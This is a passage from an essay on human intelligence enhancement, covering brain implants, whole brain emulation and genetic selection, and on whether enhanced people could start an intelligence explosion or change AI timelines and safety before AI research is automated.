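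A knapsack puzzle resembles scientific research more than a test of reaction time does. If the same pattern holds in research, stimulants would make the best researchers work harder but less well. These drugs have been available for decades, so today's rate of progress already includes any help they give. A future drug might do more, although Algernon's law is a reason to doubt that a simple chemical change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks.

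### What implants do for patients

A brain implant records the electrical activity of neurons, and software translates it into commands. The older Utah array, a stiff grid that usually has 96 channels, can work for years but typically distinguishes well under 150 neurons. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

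Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant in a patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, an enthusiasts' summary of the company's announcements, reports trials in four countries but no approval from any health regulator as of late October 2026.

Neuralink measures the speed of cursor control in bits per second. Eight bits per second is like picking the right target out of 256 once a second. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters.

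Other implants turn attempted speech into words. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes people using them at home at speeds approaching natural conversation. Neuralink has also begun a speech trial, and its *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming trial to restore vision.

These results can be life-changing for someone who can't move or speak. But a healthy person would be having brain surgery to do what they can already do with a computer mouse. The cursor implants record from brain areas that control the hands and arms, and nothing in these results suggests that the implants improve memory or reasoning.

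Brain implants also have technical problems. Some threads pulled out of place in Neuralink's first patient, and engineers had to change the software to restore performance. The company says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. That would bring implants to more people but wouldn't change what the implants can do.

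### What Merge Labs proposes

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is more openly interested in enhancement. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, reports that the company wants to connect biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI.

The company wants its device to carry more information than current implants and require much less surgery. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company plans to use ultrasound, which would greatly reduce the need for electrodes. Paradromics, a competitor, described the idea in late 2025 as combining ultrasound from outside the skull with gene therapy. If this worked, healthy people would have far less reason to refuse an implant.

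OpenAI expects brain interfaces to rely heavily on AI. Its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*, described AI systems that could interpret a person's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". The less information the signals carry, the more the AI has to guess. A person might get a great deal done with such a device, but most of the added intelligence would be in the AI, which they could also use by speaking to it.

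### The bandwidth argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would give healthy people many benefits they couldn't get from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, so a screen can show information much faster than anyone can understand it. Sending the information directly into the brain wouldn't help people understand it any faster.

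People put out information far more slowly. Zheng and Meister (2025) surveyed many human activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found that people make the choices that matter to a task at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist enters 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By the same measure, 40 words a minute is about 3 bits per second. Cursor tests give higher figures because their targets are less predictable than the next letter of a word.

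Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only what changes the outcome. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing. A skilled Rubik's cube solver makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn or which sequence to use. The many precise finger movements that carry out each decision don't count as further choices.

If people form intentions at this rate, an implant with a thousand times as many electrodes could read each intention more reliably but couldn't make people form them a thousand times faster. Better decoding also picks up words that a person is reading silently, imagining or holding back, so the person still has to confirm which ones to send. Zheng and Meister half-joke that typing through an enormously improved Neuralink might be about as fast as making a phone call.

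Even a brain implant that let scientists express their thoughts instantly would do little to speed up research. A scientist who spends a fifth of the working day typing and talking would be only 25% more productive if those tasks took no time.

But the measurements come from people using their own hands, voices and senses, and Jiang accepts that ideas might flow faster inside the brain. The two halves of the brain exchange information through about 200 million nerve fibres without putting it into words. An implant could in principle connect brain regions in a new way, or connect a brain to another person's brain or to a computer that works like an extra region. These links could bypass the 10-bit channel. They could also raise intelligence, because they would change how a person thinks, not just how fast the person can give commands. Kurzweil's forecast of a merger with AI depends on a link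 of this kind.

So 10 bits per second isn't a limit on every possible implant, but nobody knows how to build one that would avoid it. Bostrom pointed out that each brain develops its own format for ideas. The halves of one brain learn to use their connection as they grow up together, but two adult brains would have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which might take years or prove impossible.

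The number of connections is also far too small. The link between the halves of the brain has about 200,000 times as many fibres as the N1 has electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, a further 200,000-fold increase would take about 45 years. A useful link might need far fewer connections and so arrive sooner. But much of the past growth came from imaging animals with methods that doctors can't use in people.

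Jiang also doubts that implants could load skills into the brain. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and training, so copying it into someone else wouldn't produce the skill. This argument is persuasive for the piano, but researchers would gain more from loading facts and abstract concepts, and Jiang leaves open whether an implant could do that.

### How to copy a brain

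Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem of connecting to a living brain by reproducing the brain in a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in a 2008 roadmap. In their terms, a simulation only has to behave like the original, but an emulation also has to reproduce the processes inside the brain that cause the behavior.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

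Making an emulation takes three main steps:

1. **Scanning:** technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruction:** software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the points where it connects to other neurons. People correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
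3. **Simulation:** a computer calculates how signals pass through the network. Researchers adjust the model to match recordings from living brains, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

The largest maps at this level of detail are still tiny compared with a human brain:

| Brain tissue | What the map contains | How much people have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain of an adult fruit fly | About 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses | All of it, which took 33 person-years |
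| 1 cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (2025) | About 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | A small fraction |
| About 1 cubic millimetre of human cortex (2024) | About 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses | 104 cells at first release |

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The mouse project produced over a petabyte of images, so a human brain at the same detail would produce at least 1.2 million petabytes, or 1.2 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a slightly different resolution. They say that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

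Reconstruction would be expensive too. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Human neurons could cost more because they are larger and more complicated, though better AI and new kinds of microscopy should reduce the price.

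The next mouse projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of brain. If the largest map grew tenfold every five years, from one cubic millimetre in 2025, it would reach the size of a human brain around 2055. That growth rate is a guess, and the estimate covers only mapping the brain, not emulating it.

### Why a wiring diagram isn't enough

In 1986, scientists published a wiring map, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce only some of its behaviour. A connectome made with an electron microscope shows which neurons connect, but it gives little information about how strongly they affect one another or about the many chemicals that change how they respond.

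In small animals, researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording and stimulating living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible. If so, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably or how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

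Computing power is closer to what is needed. Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they used simplified neurons and took the connections from brain scans that can't show individual cells, so the simulation isn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

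The fruit fly gives better grounds for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from the connectome. They set the strength of all its synapses with a single number, tuned to one known feeding response. The model made 164 predictions that they could check by experiment, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct. This is impressive for such a simple model, but its neurons were silent unless something stimulated them, which is not how a living brain works.

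### The uploaded fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released videos of a virtual fly walking, eating and grooming itself. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). A co-founder hinted that the singularity was approaching.

*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* pointed out that Eon hadn't published a paper or detailed methods, and that nobody had independently checked its claim. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole fly brain. According to AIChief, he objected that the model lacked the strengths of the connections between neurons and the chemicals they use to signal, and that its movement system wasn't a true copy either. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science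 by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for the field to agree on definitions and tests before anyone announced success.

*The digital sphinx* responded to the claim with a deliberately absurd model in which a worm's brain controls a fly's body. After enough training, this model also produced convincing fly behaviour, so a lifelike video is very weak evidence of emulation. A better test would disable particular neurons in a model of the fly's brain and in real flies, and check whether their behaviour changed in the same way.

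Eon says it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly, and the largest map covers about 0.2% of its brain. That timeline isn't credible unless the company has methods it hasn't disclosed.

### Copies, speed and whether an emulation is AI

The first human emulation would be extremely hard to make, but it would be easy to copy, because an emulation is a program and its data. Its owner could run copies on other computers without scanning another brain. A copy of an experienced physicist would know everything the physicist knew and could start work at once. The owner could also save a copy before altering an emulation, and restore it if the change did harm. People could then try many more enhancements than they could on a living brain, although if emulations are conscious, these would be experiments on people.

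The owner could also speed up an emulation by running it on faster computers. At ten times human speed, it would do ten years of thinking in a year. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) supports the idea by noting that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but the likely gain is far smaller. A computer needs many operations to imitate one neuron, and its processors spend much of their time moving data between chips. For these reasons, Lu and colleagues' simulation ran slower than a brain.

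Suppose the first emulation ran 100 times slower than a person. If computing power per dollar rose by 40% a year, the same budget would buy human speed after about 14 years and ten times that speed after another seven. Spending more would shorten the wait only if engineers could divide the work among more chips without slowing the signals between them. A faithful emulation might also need much more computing power than Lu and colleagues' simplified neurons did.

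Chalmers classed brain emulation as AI and used it to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result will be an AI. An emulation would share most of the advantages that lead people to expect an intelligence explosion from AI, and would need the same scarce chips.

Eon groups brain emulation with human enhancement because a good upload would keep a particular person's memories, values and relationships. Keeping these could matter a great deal for safety, but it has little effect on how quickly emulations could improve themselves.

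Emulation also seems unlikely to arrive before other advanced AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and much of the field's recent progress came from using AI to trace neurons. If AI improves quickly, it may make emulation possible decades sooner, but by then AI may also be doing its own research.

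## Whether enhanced people could start or hasten an explosion

Like brain emulation, genetic enhancement is in a race with AI, but enhanced children also need time to grow up. A child conceived in 2028 will turn 25 in about 2053. If an AI company takes a year to develop each generation of its systems, it will go through 25 generations in that time, or 50 if it takes six months. A commenter on *new cause area human intelligence amplification* similarly said that an enhanced person born today wouldn't be an active researcher for at least 20–25 years.

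### Twenty-five years against a few months

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord takes the term "generation time" from fields such as population growth, where it can mean the average age of parents at the birth of their children. Enhanced people could keep an improvement loop going without becoming parents, but they would have to grow up, train as scientists and discover better methods for other parents to use. This process takes at least 25 years, or about 35 if the research and safety testing take another decade.

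A slow loop could keep pace with a fast one if each trip around it brought a much larger gain. Ord relates the two like this:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capability after the loop / capability before it)

If each generation of enhanced researchers took 25 years to grow up and enhance the next, each would have to be 32 times as capable as the last for research ability to double every five years. No enhancement method that is close to working would do that. By one estimate, AI algorithms have been tripling in efficiency every year, and even if they slowed to doubling every five years, they would become 32 times as efficient in the same 25 years. This comparison is rough because algorithmic efficiency and human research ability are different quantities.

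Enhancement methods could still improve every year, because ordinary scientists would keep working on them while the first enhanced children were at school. Each year's babies might be cleverer than the previous year's. But this progress would come from unenhanced adults, so it wouldn't be the self-reinforcing process that Good described.

Repeated selection in the laboratory could fit ten generations of embryos into about five years, but the child born at the end would still take as long as any other to grow up. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge allows 15–30 years to develop such methods and use them on a large scale, and at least 20 more for the children to grow up. He puts the total at 40–50 years or more, which means roughly 2065 to 2075.

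Millidge also estimates how large such a programme could become. If scientists had artificial wombs and each enhanced baby cost about $100,000, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million babies a year, about as many as are born in China. This very rough estimate leaves out the cost of raising them. Spending that much would increase the number of enhanced people but would not produce them sooner.

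Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In an *FAQ* on genetic enhancement, Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult methods if he thought they could bring large gains within a couple of decades. He doubts it, because researchers would have to learn by trial and error. Genetic researchers can compare the genes and abilities of living people, but nobody has similar data on interventions in adult brains. Each experiment might take months or years, since volunteers might need time to learn new ways of thinking before anyone could measure the benefit. Animal tests could help show whether a method was safe, but not whether it made people more intelligent. Eight three-year experiments in a row, for example, would take 24 years, about as long as a child takes to become a scientist.

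An emulation could have a loop as short as AI's because it is software, but Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than genetic enhancement. A contributor to the discussion *we have to upgrade* also pointed out that researchers who understood how parts of the brain compute could use that knowledge to build AI before they copied any particular person. Millidge agrees, and concludes that enhanced humans would come before AI only in a surprisingly narrow range of scenarios.

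Human generations are therefore too long to drive an explosion in which years of progress take months. Genetically enhanced people could start one only by creating a faster cycle of improvement, for example with AI, brain emulations or a way to enhance adults.

The chance that enhanced people get the opportunity depends on the AGI forecast. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this kind of problem by assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If that chance is 5% a year, starting in 2026, there is about a 25% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2053. At 10% a year, the chance falls to 6%. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a chance of about 56% that AGI won't exist by then. Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

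### What ten points would do to the supply of rare talent

The first enhanced children will probably gain only a few IQ points, which would leave them within the existing human range. They could still matter if small gains greatly increased the number of exceptional scientists.

Suppose that enhancement adds 10 points, which is more than the best of ten embryos would gain with the best score on sale. Among ordinary children, 0.135% will have an IQ above 145. Among the enhanced children, the share is 0.98%, about seven times as high. But if parents use enhancement for only 1% of births, the share for all children born that year is:

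0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 0.98% = 0.143%

The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, and about 4,900 of those children would normally have an IQ above 145. Enhancing 36,000 of the 3.6 million would add about 300 to that group, a rise of only about 6%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gain:

| Average gain for the 1% | Share of them above 145 | Rise in the number above 145 among all children born that year |
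|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points (roughly what an average IVF patient might get today) | 0.19% | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 0.38% | 2% |
| 10 points | 0.98% | 6% |
| 45 points (the low end of Branwen's estimate for cloning) | 50% | 370% |

These figures assume that the enhanced children's scores vary as much as everyone else's and that their parents are typical. Parents who pay for enhancement may score above average. If their children would have averaged 110 without it, an extra 10 points would raise the share scoring above 145 from about 1% to nearly 5%. The total number of children born that year who score above 145 would then rise by about 28%.

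Even so, each year's births supply only a small part of the workforce. If scientists work for 40 years, one year of births with 6% more people above 145 raises the number of such people at work by about 0.15%. Parents would have to use enhancement at the same rate for 40 years to raise that number by 6%.

AI research would speed up by even less, because extra researchers partly repeat one another's work. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, then 6% more researchers would make progress about 3% faster. A small gain for a few children can't add enough researchers to start an explosion. It could have a larger effect if a few exceptional people had ideas that thousands of others wouldn't.

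### Whether exceptional ability leads to exceptional research

There is good evidence that very able teenagers are more likely to become productive researchers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 talented people for decades. Its researchers chose most of them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam designed for older students. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports that their scores were associated with whether they later obtained patents, published research and won permanent university posts.

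Wai and Brown also found little evidence for a threshold above which more ability stops helping. If there were such a threshold at an IQ of 130, there would be no reason to enhance anyone to 145.

According to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, gifted students can earn doctorates, publish and obtain patents at two to eight times the general rate. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites 50 times the general rate for doctorates among students found through talent searches. If about 1% of people earn a doctorate, a 50-fold rate means that about half of those students did, which is plausible only for an extremely select group.

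Mathematics competitions offer a test at the very top of the range. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the careers of 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. If those percentages compound, a participant who scored 11 points more than another (one standard deviation in this group) would publish about a third more and receive nearly 60% more citations.

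The difference was greatest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes. That figure is imprecise because only about nine of the participants had won the medal.

These results don't show that raising someone's IQ would have the same effect. Olympiad participants enjoy mathematics enough to spend years practising it, and a higher polygenic score might not produce that interest. Success at the Olympiad could also help their careers by giving them confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge in their *Online Appendix* (2020) that they couldn't directly test whether Olympiad scores themselves had such an effect. Even in this group, only 22% took a doctorate in mathematics.

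The association is much weaker in the general population. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science. If the whole association were causal, 10 extra IQ points would raise achievement by only about 0.13 standard deviations. This estimate may be too low for future scientists, because the analysis relied mainly on self-reported achievements and left out studies of gifted students.

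Upbringing and effort also matter. Students in the precocious youth study who had more scientific opportunities before university later earned more science doctorates and patents, even after researchers partly controlled for mathematical ability. Those who became leaders in science and technology also worked longer hours. An enhanced child with poor schooling could easily achieve less than an unenhanced child with good teachers.

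The Olympiad data also suggest that helping people who have already shown their ability could produce more exceptional researchers well before 2053. Participants from low-income countries published 34% less than people from rich countries with the same scores, and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that participants as a whole would have published about 10% more if those from poorer countries had been as productive as the rest, though some of them may have preferred other work.

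None of this evidence applies to people far beyond the existing human range. In his Nautilus essay, Hsu estimated very roughly that choosing the better version of every relevant gene could raise intelligence by 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of more than 1,000. His estimate assumes that the genes' effects keep adding up in people very unlike anyone researchers have studied. If it were even partly right, calculations based on Olympiad medallists would greatly underestimate what enhanced people could do, although those people would still take years to grow up.

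### Faster, slower or safer AI

Enhancement could change when advanced AI arrives before any enhanced child has grown up. Benson-Tilsen warns in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that AI companies might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them. A government might also push AI harder if a rival country was enhancing its population without sharing the technology.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that the prospect of enhanced scientists would weaken the case for building AGI, but he presumes in the *FAQ* that the effect isn't very large, since many AI developers want money, power or status and would find another justification. Fear of enhanced people probably has just as little effect today, because AI companies are already racing each other and few of them can be worrying about competitors who would reach adulthood in the 2050s.

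Once enhanced people were old enough to work, money and status would probably draw many of them to AI. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that AI development makes better use of extra brainpower than AI safety does. Developers can test an idea on existing systems and combine it with others' ideas, so thousands of fairly clever people can work at the same time. In his view, the hardest safety problems concern systems that don't exist yet, and solving them depends on a few extremely able, patient people with good judgement. If that's right, the modest gains that arrive first would help AI developers more than safety researchers.

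Speeding up AGI development and safety research equally wouldn't change which finishes first. Suppose people need 20 more years to build AGI and 40 to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the safety methods in 20. In this example, enhancement would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as AGI development for the safety methods to come first.

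Benson-Tilsen nevertheless has a serious argument that it might. He argues on his blog tsvibt that people need more understanding to build a beneficial AI than a dangerous one. Developers who fail to build AGI can learn from the failure and try again, but not if they build one that kills everyone. People therefore have to solve the safety problem largely in theory, where greater intelligence should help most.

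He also hopes that enhanced people would change AI developers' minds. Developers can dismiss critics who know less about AI than they do, but would find it harder to dismiss large numbers of obviously cleverer and better-informed people who all said that AGI was too dangerous to build. This would work only if enhanced people agreed about the danger, and very clever people today disagree about it.

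*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book that argues against building superintelligence with present methods. A page on its website, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, argues that enhanced researchers would only have to be clever enough to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, not become vast superintelligences themselves. According to the page, this could go well if the people were visibly altruistic to begin with and their intelligence rose slowly. But a slow rise would also give superintelligent AI more time to arrive first.

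Millidge thinks enhanced people could be harder to trust than AI. Developers can copy an AI system, inspect some of its reasoning and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. They can't do any of this with a person, and researchers would have to wait about 20 years to see the results of an experiment in shaping someone's character. His objection is strong if a society plans to hand its future to millions of people with IQs of 300, but weaker if enhancement produces a few thousand more people like today's best scientists, because societies have long lived with such people.

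Modest enhancement would probably hasten AI slightly if companies were free to develop it, because they have the money and work on problems whose solutions are easy to test. If AI development were banned, the risk would be that brilliant people developed new theories on ordinary computers, where inspectors would struggle to detect the work. If the ban lasted long enough for enhanced people to grow up, they might make it harder to enforce.

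A successful ban would also give Benson-Tilsen's plan its best chance. With a 10% chance of AGI each year, getting enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.9^40 − 0.9^50, or about one percentage point, which matches his estimate. With a 5% chance each year, the reduction would be about five points. Both figures assume that enhancement ends the danger as soon as it arrives. If enhancement had only a one-in-five chance of ending the danger, the reductions would be 0.2 points and one point.

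### What happens if AI comes first

AI might also bring human enhancement sooner, for instance by speeding up the stem-cell research behind laboratory-made eggs, but the children would still take about 20 years to grow up. If AI made the development work in Millidge's estimate ten times faster, his 15–30 years would shrink to 1.5–3, and the total would still be about 22 years. If doctors insisted on seeing one group of children reach adulthood before they attempted larger changes, the total would be more than 40 years.

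Better algorithms may not improve polygenic scores much either. The sudden improvement Hsu expected from a million genomes hasn't clearly arrived, even though researchers have studied the genetics of education in about three million people. Education is an imperfect substitute for intelligence, so Hsu could still be right about a million genomes from people who had taken good IQ tests. In that case, the main obstacle would be persuading that many people to take the tests, and AI can't do much about that.

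AI could help much more with the methods that don't involve children. It might find a safe way to change an adult brain, or solve the problems that make emulation difficult. One argument in *we have to upgrade* is that emulation is a promising project for early AGI, because people could go on enhancing the emulations afterwards. Human minds might then join an intelligence explosion that AI had already started, which some people would prefer to a future in which machines leave everyone behind.

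Whether enhanced people or the explosion comes first therefore depends mostly on how fast AI advances. If AI can do all AI research by about 2030, a child conceived in 2028 will be about one year old at that point. Enhanced children couldn't help start the explosion in that case, but they could matter later if it faded early.

If an explosion takes until about 2050, the children whose parents have used embryo screening since 2020 will be at most 30, but there will be few of them, with small gains at most. Children from repeated selection would still be very young, even if the technique worked in the mid-2040s. They might have longer to catch up than after an early explosion. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a future in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045, and predicts that progress would then accelerate more slowly than after early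 automation.

Only a halt lasting several decades would give strongly enhanced people a good chance of arriving before the AI that the halt prevented. They would then have to decide whether to build it. The last row of the table assumes a halt until about 2080.

| When AI can do all AI research | Likely order of arrival | What enhanced people could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 2030 | Automated AI research, then any AI-driven explosion, then perhaps enhanced adults or emulations made with AI's help, then enhanced children reaching working age in the 2050s | Join an explosion or adapt to it, but not start it |
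| About 2050 | A few slightly enhanced researchers, then automated AI research, then strongly enhanced adults around 2070 | Hasten AI slightly, or help a little with safety |
| After a halt until about 2080 | Slightly enhanced researchers in the 2050s, then strongly enhanced adults around 2070, then automated AI research | Become the first greater-than-human intelligence, and either start an explosion by building AI or emulations, or keep the halt in place |
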